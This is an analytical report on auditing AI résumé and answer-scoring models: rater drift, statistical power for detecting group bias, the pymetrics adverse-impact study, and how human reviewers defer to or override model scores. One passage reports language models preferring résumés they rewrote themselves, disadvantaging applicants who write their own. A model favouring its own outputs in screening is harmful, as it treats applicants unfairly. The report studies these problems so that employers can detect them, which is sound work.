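A change in the average gap between human and model scores can come from the raters or from the model. Testing organisations separate the two by having current raters re-score old answers, a practice called trend scoring. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes it as common when a test reuses open-ended questions.

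If the employer has both its raters and its model re-score the same old answers, it can split the change into parts:

change in average gap = change in raters − change in model + effect of new answers

Suppose the average gap moves from 0 to −0.20, so people now score new applicants 0.20 points lower than the model does. When a set of old answers is scored again, the model gives the same average as before, but the raters' average is 0.15 points lower. The raters' new strictness then accounts for 0.15 of the 0.20, and the remaining 0.05 comes from the new applicants' answers or from chance. The raters need retraining, and adjusting the model would be a mistake.

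Detecting a 0.2-point change in the raters requires re-scoring about 120 old answers (7.85 × 0.60/0.2²), which takes 40 hours. The 0.60 is the variance of the difference between two independent ratings of one answer, because each rating has an error variance of 0.30 at a reliability of 0.76. The employer should mix the old answers in with new ones so that the raters don't know which are old.

The choice of which old answers to re-score also affects the result. If the average score is 3, answers that one rater scored 5 will average only about 4.5 when another equally strict rater scores them, because some of the original 5s were lucky. An employer that re-scores only its best past applicants would wrongly conclude that its raters had become stricter. Donoghue and Sgammato mention both samples with equal numbers from each score level and samples that match the original distribution of scores.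 A random or proportional sample is safer for an employer that wants a simple average.

### Applications written with AI

AI-written applications can cause drift without any change to the model, the raters or the questions. Suppose the model scores AI-written answers 0.4 points higher than raters do, which puts applicants who write their own answers at a disadvantage. If the share of AI-written answers rises from 20% to 70%, the average gap between model and human scores will move by 0.2 points.

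There is evidence that language models favour text they wrote themselves. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had language models write alternative versions of 2,245 human-written résumés. After controlling for quality, they found that major models preferred their own versions to the human ones, with a bias of 67% to 82%. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people with human-written résumés. Telling the model to ignore a résumé's origin, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%. The study tested models of the GPT-4o generation, so an employer should test its current model instead of assuming a bias of this size.

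In Privacy International's tests, CVs written by ChatGPT scored higher than the human ones on both platforms, even with placeholder text in place of a degree. This comparison is weaker evidence of a preference for AI writing, because the platforms may just have rewarded matching keywords. According to the *Technical Annex* (2026), the researchers pasted the whole job listing into ChatGPT, while the human CVs were bare-bones lists of education and work experience.

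An employer can test its model by having a language model rewrite some old answers without adding any facts, then comparing the scores of the two versions. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) used a similar approach with résumés and found that even systems that ranked candidates fairly well could be very sensitive to how a résumé presented the same competence. This test is more practical than trying to identify which applicants used AI, because detection tools are unreliable.

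Human scores may not reveal the drift if AI-written text misleads the raters as well as the model. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found that before language models spread, a proposal tailored to a freelance job signalled effort, which predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Language models made tailoring easy. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied about 5 million cover letters on Freelancer.com, which introduced an AI writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks from employers then fell by 52%, while the correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%. Employers had apparently learned to give tailored letters less weight. A model trained on earlier human scores would have kept scoring those letters highly until someone retrained it.

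People don't always adjust so well. In experiments with employers and startup investors, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (*Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, 2026) estimated that giving applicants access to ChatGPT made screening 4% to 9% less accurate. But accuracy improved for applicants from non-English-speaking countries, perhaps because ChatGPT removed language errors that had hidden their ability.

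If the raters and the model are misled in the same way, their agreement stays high while predictive validity falls. The employer then needs evidence that applicants can't produce with a language model, such as results from a supervised exercise at the next stage. Suppose model scores normally correlate 0.25 with those results, as they did at the federal employer. The employer would need results from about 330 applicants to notice a fall to 0.10. The invented employer advances 40 people a week, so if all of them take the exercise, it could notice the fall in about eight weeks without extra human scoring.

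## How many human scores does it take to find bias against a group?

An employer can tell whether a group passes less often than others from model scores and demographic data alone, but it needs human scores to find out whether the model underrates the group. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the invented employer's applicants and the model scores it 0.2 points too low. Detecting this takes about 2,640 human scores from a simple random sample, or about 502 if raters score equal numbers from the group and from everyone else.

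### Comparing pass rates

Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for one demographic group than for the most selected group. US guidelines from 1978 measure it by the four-fifths rule. The impact ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. As Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, explain, the difference must also be statistically significant, which means a z of at least 1.96 in this test:

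z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p̂ is the selection rate of both groups combined. Suppose 75 of the 500 applicants in the invented employer's smaller group advance (15%), and 1,925 of the other 9,500 do (20.3%). The impact ratio is then 0.74 and z is 2.9, so the result meets both conditions.

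The four-fifths rule may no longer be official, but the ratio is still a convenient benchmark. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines that contain the rule. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commission voted on 8 December 2026 to withdraw them, but that employers remain liable for adverse impact.

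The ratio alone is unreliable when few people from a group apply. If 30 people apply and each has the same 20% chance of passing as everyone else, their impact ratio will fall below 0.8 about a quarter of the time. The significance test prevents most of these false alarms, but it misses most real differences in a group this small. The result is significant only if at most one of the 30 passes, when six would be expected.

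To tell pass rates of 20% and 16% apart with 80% power, an employer needs this many people in each group:

n = 7.85 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84)/0.04² ≈ 1,445

The number needed depends heavily on how selective the employer is. Detecting an impact ratio of 0.8 takes about 385 people per group if the pass rates are 50% and 40%, but about 6,740 if they are 5% and 4%.

The invented employer needs fewer applicants from its small group, about 780, because it can compare them with a much larger group. Reaching that number would still take more than a year and a half, or nearly four years if only 40% of applicants disclosed their race. The measured ratio would fall below 0.8 only about half the time, however much data the employer had, because 16% is exactly four-fifths of 20%.

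### Adverse impact at pymetrics

Bommasani and colleagues studied 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a vendor whose online games are meant to measure applicants' traits, such as risk tolerance and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model marked each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". At the average position, it recommended 58% of applicants, and employers typically rejected the rest.

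When the researchers pooled all the applications, they found no breach of the four-fifths rule. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The results were different when the researchers analyzed each position separately.

| Group | Recommendation rate, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
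|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The researchers had enough race data to test 772 of the 1,746 positions. After correcting for the number of tests, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 (10.6%). Without the correction, the count was 136 (17.6%). They used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter limit so that, on average, no more than 5% of the positions it flags are flagged by chance, or about four of the 82.

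If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Gender made much less difference. The models had an adverse impact against women at 17 positions and against men at one.

Pooling can hide such differences because they may offset each other. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a model that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Pooling can also hide differences that don't offset each other. The average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.84 across positions, so ordinary variation between models would put some of them below the 0.8 limit. In computer and mathematical jobs, the average was 0.81, yet 8 of 48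 positions showed adverse impact.

Testing every position separately has a drawback too, because a test on a small sample can miss a real difference. The 82 positions received an average of about 490 applications from Black applicants, compared with about 170 at the other positions tested, so some of the other positions may have had adverse impact that the test could not detect. An employer with many jobs that each have few applicants should therefore test each job and also average the within-job group differences across all jobs. The average uses all the data without mixing jobs that have different pass rates.

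About 60% of applicants had no race on record. The researchers had no names from which to guess it, and they left those applicants out, along with positions where fewer than 30 people had reported their race. They expect their results to understate the problem, which is probably true of the number of people and positions affected. But the true share of positions affected could be higher or lower than 10.6%, depending on how the people who reported their race differ from those who did not.

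The vendor's own researchers had earlier found no difference large enough to prompt legal scrutiny, but they pooled the applications. Pymetrics also tried to remove group differences from each model before clients used it, and outside researchers confirmed this for seven models in a study it funded. A model can pass such a check on one set of people and still have adverse impact among those who apply for a particular job. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. Harver's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* cites an outside audit and says that racial and ethnic groups have "nearly equal chances of advancing".

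The researchers had no data on applicants' ability or job performance, so the study does not show that the employers broke the law or that the models' selections were poor. The study also applies an American standard to a worldwide pool of applicants. Only 16% of them listed the United States as their country, and more than half listed no country.

### Repeated rejection by one vendor's models

Bias in a vendor's model can affect the same applicant at several employers. Pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one company. Of its applicants, 10% of those who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten were recommended for none. Both shares are higher than they would be if the decisions were independent.

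For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies and found that rejections were close to independent. But the invented applicants were made about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and weaker ones would be rejected repeatedly even by unrelated employers. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the repetition comes from sharing a vendor. The 4% is also only about 20 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions.

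The researchers also had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants. Each of the 939 applicants with results got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But an applicant would have to apply to 25 positions similar to those they had chosen to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. If the models' decisions were independent, 10 would be enough. An employer cannot detect this pattern from its own data alone.

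### How many human scores show that the model underrates a group?

A group may pass less often because the model underrates its answers, or because its answers are weaker by the rubric. Human scores can separate these explanations. If the average scoring gap (human score minus model score) is 0.2 points higher for the group than for everyone else, the model's scores put the group at a 0.2-point disadvantage compared with the raters' scores.

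If the group's answers are as good as everyone else's, an error of 0.2 points lowers its pass rate from 20% to about 14%, and about 32 of its 500 members miss the cut-off each year because of the error. Model scores at the invented employer have a standard deviation of 0.78, and the cut-off is 0.84 standard deviations above the average. Taking 0.2 points off everyone in the group therefore has the same effect as raising its cut-off to 1.10 standard deviations above the average.

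The number of human scores needed to detect the error is:

n = 7.85 × σ²/δ² × (1/a + 1/(1 − a))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scoring gap (0.8), δ is the underrating (0.2), and a is the group's share of the human-scored applicants. The last term is about 21 when a is 5% and 4 when a is 50%.

| Which applicants people score | From the group | From everyone else | Total | Rater time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
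| Simple random sample | 132 | 2,508 | 2,640 | 880 hours |
| Equal numbers | 251 | 251 | 502 | 167 hours |
| The yearly audit sample, plus extra applicants from the group | 171 | 475 | 646 | 215 hours, of which 49 are extra |

The last design suits the invented employer best. Its yearly audit sample of 500 already includes about 475 people outside the group and 25 in it, so raters only need to score another 146 group members, chosen at random, for a total of 171. In estimates about all applicants, each of these 171 then counts as about three people, and each of the 475 counts as twenty.

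Most employers have too few applicants to detect smaller errors. Underrating the group by 0.1 points would still cut its pass rate to about 17%, but detecting that error requires human scores for about 1,000 people from the group and as many from outside it. Only half that many people from the group apply in a year.

Pass rates can give an early warning of bias without any human scores. If the model underrates the group by 0.2 points and the group's answers are as good as everyone else's, one year's results have about a 95% chance of meeting both conditions for adverse impact. The employer can then use rater time to find the cause. But equal pass rates do not rule out underrating. If the group's answers were good enough for a 28% pass rate, the same error would lower it to 20%, the same as everyone else's.

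An average gap of zero does not rule out bias either. Suppose the model's correlation with human scores is 0.60 for the group instead of 0.70, because the model misses some of what makes the group's answers good. The group's model scores would then be less spread out, so even with the same average, fewer of its members would reach the cut-off, and its pass rate would be about 16%. Detecting this difference in correlation takes about 520 human scores for each group, more than the 500 group members who apply in a year.

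### When the raters share the bias

These calculations treat human scores as the standard, but raters may underrate the group too. The comparison then measures only a difference:

measured underrating = the model's underrating − the raters' underrating

If the human raters and the model both underrate the group by 0.2 points, the employer will measure zero bias. If the raters underrate it by 0.3 and the model by 0.2, the model will seem to overrate the group by 0.1, and an employer that corrected for this would make the model's bias worse. Collecting more human scores makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error caused by the raters' own bias.

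A model can easily pick up its raters' bias in training. Campion writes that machine learning is "incapable of subjectivity and bias", but this is true only in that a model has no feelings about applicants. The pymetrics models were not given names or photographs. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*) she guessed that behaviour in the games acted as a proxy for race. She also pointed out that the models were trained on data from each firm's current employees, who were probably not very diverse.

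An employer can hide applicants' identities from its raters by removing names, photographs and other direct signs of group membership. This takes little effort and removes the most obvious source of bias, but raters can still infer a lot from a college, a club or an applicant's wording. Recorded interviews are harder to mask because a transcript hides the face and voice but also removes any aspects of delivery the rubric asks raters to judge. Masking also doesn't fix a rubric that rewards behavior irrelevant to the job but more common in one group.

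To test for bias directly, an employer can make two versions of an application that differ only in a group signal, such as a name, and compare their scores. Economists have long sent such paired applications to employers. In one experiment with 83,000 applications, according to Bommasani and colleagues, employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names for 7% of positions.

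Testing a model this way takes no human scores. If the difference between the two versions' scores has a standard deviation of 0.3, 18 pairs are enough to detect an average difference of 0.2 points, and about 280 to detect 0.05. Testing raters takes more work. A rater who saw both versions would notice, so two raters have to score one version each, and their random errors give the difference a variance of 0.60. Detecting a bias of 0.2 points then takes about 118 pairs, or 236 human scores (79 hours). The employer can make pairs from anyone's application, so it doesn't matter how few members of the group apply.

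Paired applications test only the signal that changes between them. A name can suggest social class or age as well as race, so a difference in scores may have more than one explanation. Finding no difference is weak evidence that a model is unbiased, because it can be unaffected by names and still give lower scores to a style of writing that is more common in one group. At pymetrics there was no name to change, so a test with names would have found nothing.

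Job performance data can be used to test for bias without relying on the raters' scores. If the model underrates a group, the group's members should perform better in the job than other people hired with the same model scores. But the difference is tiny when scores predict performance weakly. With a predictive validity of 0.20, an underrating of 0.2 points corresponds to about 0.05 standard deviations of performance (0.20 × 0.2/0.78), and detecting that would take nearly 6,000 hires from each group. Supervisors' ratings may also have the same bias as the raters' scores. Output and staff turnover are less prone to this problem, but they can still be biased if managers give some groups worse assignments.

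Of the three methods, paired applications give the clearest answer per hour of rater time, though masking is still worth doing. Job performance data can expose a gross error at a very large employer, but they cannot replace paired applications or masking at an employer that hires a few hundred people a year.

### Has machine scoring increased adverse impact?

Campion reports that none of the main published studies of machine scoring found an increase in adverse impact, and that some found a slight reduction. These findings are compatible with the pymetrics results. The studies he reviews mostly compare a model with human raters, so a model that copied its raters' bias exactly would also show no increase. Bommasani and colleagues had no human scores for the same applicants and measured only differences between groups. Stanford HAI goes too far in saying that the tools "increase racial bias",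 because their study does not show what would have happened without the tools.

Inaccuracy may also slightly reduce a model's adverse impact. A model that scored at random would have no adverse impact, so one that copies raters imperfectly would tend to have less than the raters do. The federal employer's model correlated 0.70 with a three-rater total whose reliability was 0.91. If group differences carry over to model scores in the same way as other differences between applicants, this inaccuracy alone would shrink them by about 23% relative to the spread of scores (1 − 0.70/0.91). If a fifth of other applicants passed the cut-off, a group with a 14% pass rate under human raters would have a pass rate of about 15% under the model.

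Campion describes several studies that tried to reduce group differences by adjusting how a model combined applicants' data. The adjustments slightly reduced both adverse impact and validity. One exception, a study he co-wrote, used machine scoring of past experience to add information about applicants' skills, which improved the prediction of job performance while reducing adverse impact.

An employer can check the claim for its own model by comparing the group's pass rate under human scoring with its pass rate under the model. With human scores for 171 members of the group, the pass rate under human scoring has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the check would reveal a large difference but not a small one.

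## Do people still judge for themselves once they have seen the model's score?

People judge only partly for themselves once they have seen the model's score. In experiments, recommendations changed people's hiring choices even when they rated the advice poor or said they trusted human advice more. The effect ranged from about 5 to about 40 percentage points, depending on the task. An employer that wants independent human scores should therefore collect them before raters see the model's. Letting reviewers overrule the model may not improve decisions, because many overrides are wrong.

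### How far do people follow a recommendation?

Experiments on hiring have found two opposite errors. Reviewers sometimes accept a model's score in place of their own judgment (deference, or automation bias), and sometimes reject good advice because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion).

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found the strongest deference. The researchers recruited 575 people in the United States from an online panel, not from among recruiters, and had usable data from 528. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. They simulated the AI's recommendations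 so that they could control how biased the recommendations were.

For high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner, participants without advice chose both white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the other two. At the 90% rate, each white candidate had a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others had a 55% chance, an impact ratio of 0.58. When the AI had a milder bias, copied from three real language models, participants favoured white candidates 75% of the time, close to the AI's 74%.

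Participants who thought the AI's recommendations were poor still tended to follow them. When the AI advised against the white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose both of those candidates. This comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The four candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse one. The experiment therefore shows how people break ties, and they may resist bad advice more when the résumés contradict it. But ties are common in hiring. At the invented employer, applicants just above and just below the cut-off are nearly interchangeable, and a biased score could determine which of them a reviewer picks.

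Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, tested whether people follow advice that the résumés contradict. They asked 694 French professionals who screen applications to compare two résumés for a job as an HR manager, one of which fitted the job description much better. Some participants got no recommendation, and others got a right or wrong one from either the head of a recruitment agency or an algorithm. Participants said they trusted the human expert more, yet wrong advice from the algorithm led them to favour the unsuitable résumé. The researchers had expected wrong human advice to have more influence. The study used only one pair of résumés, so the result may not hold for other jobs, but it suggests that asking reviewers whether they trust a model is a poor way to find out whether they defer to it.

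An experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found much weaker deference (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). In it, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants. The HR professionals earned more if the person they picked had done more sums correctly in five minutes. About a third of participants worked without AI, another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from an AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

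Even when the AI's overall grade for one applicant was two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. They followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants without AI favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the discriminatory AI. The discriminatory AI could reverse the preference even though people mostly ignored its advice, probably because their own preference was weak.

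Two features of the design may explain why these professionals deferred so much less than the Americans. Their pay depended on choosing well, whereas Wilson and colleagues paid everyone a flat fee. They had also stated which characteristics they preferred before they saw any applicants, and had seen a table of their answers, which may have made them stick to their own views.

The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That conclusion is fair for individuals who accept or reject one recommendation at a time, but the experiment did not test systemic oversight of many decisions together.

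### Recruiters who also searched for themselves

Reviewers in these experiments could only choose among the candidates they were shown. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters can also look for candidates themselves, and the results were more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs that the portal's recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, an AI recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Whether or not they checked the list, recruiters could then search the database by hand. They contacted about 23 people per job.

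Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance as the rate at which recruiters contacted women in the database, divided by the rate for men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates.

| Candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top picks, all jobs | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list (21,695 jobs) | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list (37,070 jobs) | 0.854 |
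| – of these, people from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| – of these, people the recruiter found afterwards | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination of human and AI is "more than the sum of its parts". However, recruiters chose when to check the list, often based on the industry and how hard the job looked, so the jobs where they checked it may already have differed from the others.

The jobs where recruiters checked the AI's list seem to have differed from the jobs where they skipped it. The AI produced a list for every job, whether or not anyone looked at it, and no recruiter could have influenced those lists. Its top picks had a ratio of 0.710 for the jobs where recruiters checked the list and 0.699 for all jobs, which implies about 0.68 for the jobs where they skipped it. The jobs themselves therefore probably account for a difference of about 0.03. Kaya and Bogers attribute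 a gap of 0.041 to the combination, but most of that gap may have nothing to do with checking the list.

The comparison within the checked jobs is more convincing. The AI's top picks for those jobs had a ratio of 0.710, and the people recruiters contacted from its list had a ratio of 0.791. The recruiters therefore corrected part of the imbalance, even though the site hid candidates' names, photographs and genders from them. The ratio also rose at each step, from the CVs recruiters saw to the ones they opened to the people they contacted. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer attention led to fairer choices, which is plausible, but their data cannot prove it.

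A balanced list may not be accurate. The study compares women and men in the whole database, not just those qualified for each job, and Jobindex does not know whom its clients hired. A randomised trial would give clearer evidence about the combination. *AI Integration in Hiring* (Ali et al., 2026) describes a registered trial in which an AI tool assesses some applicants' CVs before recruiters make the final decision. The trial is meant to measure the effect on both selection and the quality of the people hired.

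### How visible scores spoil validation

Deference is especially harmful when an employer uses human scores to check the model. If raters see the model's score and move towards it, the employer is partly comparing the model with itself.

Suppose that raters move a share w of the way from their own score to the model's. Put both scores on a standardised scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let H be the score a rater would have given blind, M the model score, and r the true correlation between them. The rater then records (1 − w)H + wM, and the correlation that the employer measures is:

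measured correlation = ((1 − w)r + w) / √((1 − w)² + w² + 2w(1 − w)r)

If the true correlation is 0.50 and raters move 30% of the way toward the model's score, the measured correlation is 0.65/√0.79, or about 0.73. The invented employer's model had a correlation of 0.70 when raters scored blind. If the true correlation fell to 0.50 and raters had meanwhile begun to see the model's scores, the model would appear to have improved slightly.

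| How far raters move towards the model score | Measured correlation if the true one is 0 | If it is 0.50 | If it is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (blind scoring) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

With raters who move halfway, a model that scores at random would pass the testing field's minimum of 0.70.

The scoring gap also shrinks. The recorded human score minus the model score is (1 − w)(H − M), so when w is 30%, every gap is 30% smaller. If the model starts scoring everyone 0.2 points too low, the employer will see a shift of only 0.14. With 126 human scores and an alarm limit based on blind scoring, the employer's chance of noticing falls from 80% to 50%. If the model underrates one group by 0.2 points, the employer will again measure 0.14, and a correction of that size would leave the group's scores still 0.06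 points too low.

Showing raters the model's score can also make the audit miss false rejections. In the first section's example, the model gave an applicant 3.2 and a blind rater gave her a 4. A rater who saw the 3.2 and moved 30% of the way toward it would give her about 3.8. If human scores average 3, an applicant needs about 3.9 to be in the top fifth, so the audit would no longer flag her.

The 30% is an assumption, and the hiring experiments don't provide a better figure because most of them measured choices between candidates rather than scores on a rubric. An employer can measure its own figure by randomly assigning some applicants to raters who see the model's score and others to raters who don't, then comparing the standard deviation of the gap between the human and model scores in the two groups. If it is 0.8 for blind raters and 0.56 for the others, w is 30%. Detecting a w of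 30% with 80% power takes about 62 applicants in each group (7.85/(ln 0.7)²), or 41 hours of scoring in total. Detecting a w of 10% would take about 700 in each group.

### When overrides make decisions worse

The opposite worry is that people defer too little. In a yes-or-no decision, an override is either a correction or a new mistake, so:

final accuracy = model's accuracy + share of decisions corrected − share of decisions spoiled

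If the model is usually right, reviewers have more chances to overturn a right answer than to correct a wrong one. They improve the results only if more than half of their overrides are right.

The most detailed figures come from an experiment in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which argues that people pay less attention when an AI is good, so a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge 44 applications for a software engineering job by the candidates' mathematical ability alone. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was, practised on 12 applications with feedback, and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

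| Accuracy of the AI | Recommendations that recruiters followed | Recruiters' correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The difference between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a 10-point scale that also counted how confident recruiters were, the difference was of borderline significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). Recruiters with the 85% AI also do not seem to have stopped paying attention, since they spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. The group with the weaker AI spent longer.

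Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He points out that the two groups' instructions differed in several phrases (such as "a few mistakes" instead of "some mistakes") as well as in the percentage, so nobody can tell what the recruiters were reacting to. According to the published figures, recruiters also followed a 75% accurate AI only 53% of the time and still got 75% right. To do that, they would have had to reject about 95% of its wrong recommendations, which is hard to believe of people who got 72% right unaided.

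Collins's main objection is that recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI would have done better to accept all its recommendations. Out of every 100 recommendations, 85 were right and 15 wrong, and the published rates show that recruiters followed about 74. Since their final accuracy was 74.4%, they must have followed about 67 of the right recommendations and 7 of the wrong ones. Their 26 overrides therefore corrected about 8 errors and introduced about 18. Even when the AI was almost perfect, and recruiters had been told so in their instructions, they overrode 15% of its recommendations.

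Gaudeul and colleagues also found that most of their participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and that participants with AI earned no more on average than those without it. The AI's advantage may have been inflated, though, because the researchers trained it on the same 528 applicants that the participants judged.

Evidence from real hiring supports the same conclusion. Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that used a job test to recruit for low-skilled service jobs such as data entry. Managers chose worse candidates than the ones the algorithm recommended, across more than 300,000 hires, according to Human Resources Online's *When algorithms outdo recruiters in hiring success rates*. Hoffman says in Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution* that the researchers judged workers mainly by how long they stayed, and by productivity where they had the data.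 Length of stay is a crude measure, because a manager who hires an able worker will seem to have chosen badly if that worker soon leaves for a better job. But turnover is expensive in such jobs, and the sample is far larger than in any of the experiments.

Kuncel and colleagues (2013) reached a related conclusion in a meta-analysis of hiring and university admissions. When experts and a formula used the same information about candidates, the formula predicted later performance better. The meta-analysis studied how people combine information, not how they override scores, but a reviewer who weighs a model score against a general impression is doing much the same thing.

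These results are a good reason not to let reviewers overrule a validated model at will. They are weaker evidence against overrides based on facts the model did not have. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study saw short extracts and were unlikely to have useful information that the AI lacked. In practice, a reviewer may notice that an upload cut off half the answer or that a transcript is garbled. Overrides made for such reasons, or after a model has broken down, are likely to be right.

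If the invented employer reinstated every rejected applicant whom a single rater put above the cut-off, only about half of them would have been wrongly rejected. The employer should therefore require a second blind rater to agree before it reinstates anyone.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways oversight can be effective. In a handover, people take over when the system fails. In error detection, they notice bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, people and AI together do better than either would alone. Dell'Acqua's recruiters who used the 85% accurate AI detected about half of its errors but fell well short of synergy, because their combined accuracy was 74%, below the AI's accuracy alone. An employer should decide which of the three it needs. Handover requires only that someone competent is available when the model breaks down, whereas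 synergy requires reviewers who are usually right when they disagree with the model.

### Which remedies work?

The best remedy is to have raters record a score before they see the model's, because a number they haven't seen can't influence their score. None of the experiments above tested this, since they all showed people the advice together with the applications.

Raters can score blind without making individual decisions less accurate. Moving towards the model's score can make a rater more accurate, because the rater and the model make different errors. At the invented employer, moving 30% of the way would cut a rater's average squared error from 0.30 to about 0.18. If the rater instead scores blind and the employer's software then averages the two scores, the error falls to 0.16. The employer gets slightly better decisions and keeps a blind score that it can use to check the model.

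The software should lock the blind score before it displays anything else. If the employer also wants to know whether raters would change their scores after seeing the model's, it can show them the model score afterwards and record any revision separately. The size of the revisions gives a rough measure of deference with very little extra work, although raters may change a score less once they have committed to it.

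Raters can sometimes guess the model's decision from how the employer picks cases. If they know that an audit contains only rejected applicants, hiding the scores achieves little. The employer should include some applicants who passed, and mix borderline cases with ordinary ones. The invented employer's random 5% sample does this automatically, since about a fifth of its applicants have passed.

A second remedy is for the employer to take old applications on which several raters agree, attach a wrong model score to each, and mix them into the reviewers' normal work. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux did essentially this in their experiment, and their participants failed the test. It is a good way to measure whether reviewers catch errors, but there is little evidence that it makes them more alert.

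Measuring how often reviewers catch planted errors takes a fair number of cases. If they catch 12 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from 39% to 78%. With 30 of 50, the range is 46% to 72%. The errors should also be realistic in size, because reviewers who notice a score of 1 on a brilliant application may still miss an error of one point. The errors must be planted in copies of applications, so that no real applicant's result depends on a false score.

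Giving reviewers more time is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers suggest this may be why gender balance varied from month to month. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the weaker AI spent 50% longer on each application than those with no AI, and their accuracy was about three percentage points higher. But they also had the AI's advice, so the extra time may not explain the improvement. In the laboratory, Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent 20 to 30 seconds on each application and Wilson's participants had under a minute per résumé, whereas a rater at the invented employer takes 20 minutes. People who have worked through a rubric for 20 minutes may hold on to their own view more firmly, but none of these studies tested that.

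Reviewers also need the authority to disagree. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants after the study and found that these professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The interviewees also wanted more guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. An employer can address both with a short written list of valid reasons for an override and a regular report on how past overrides turned out.

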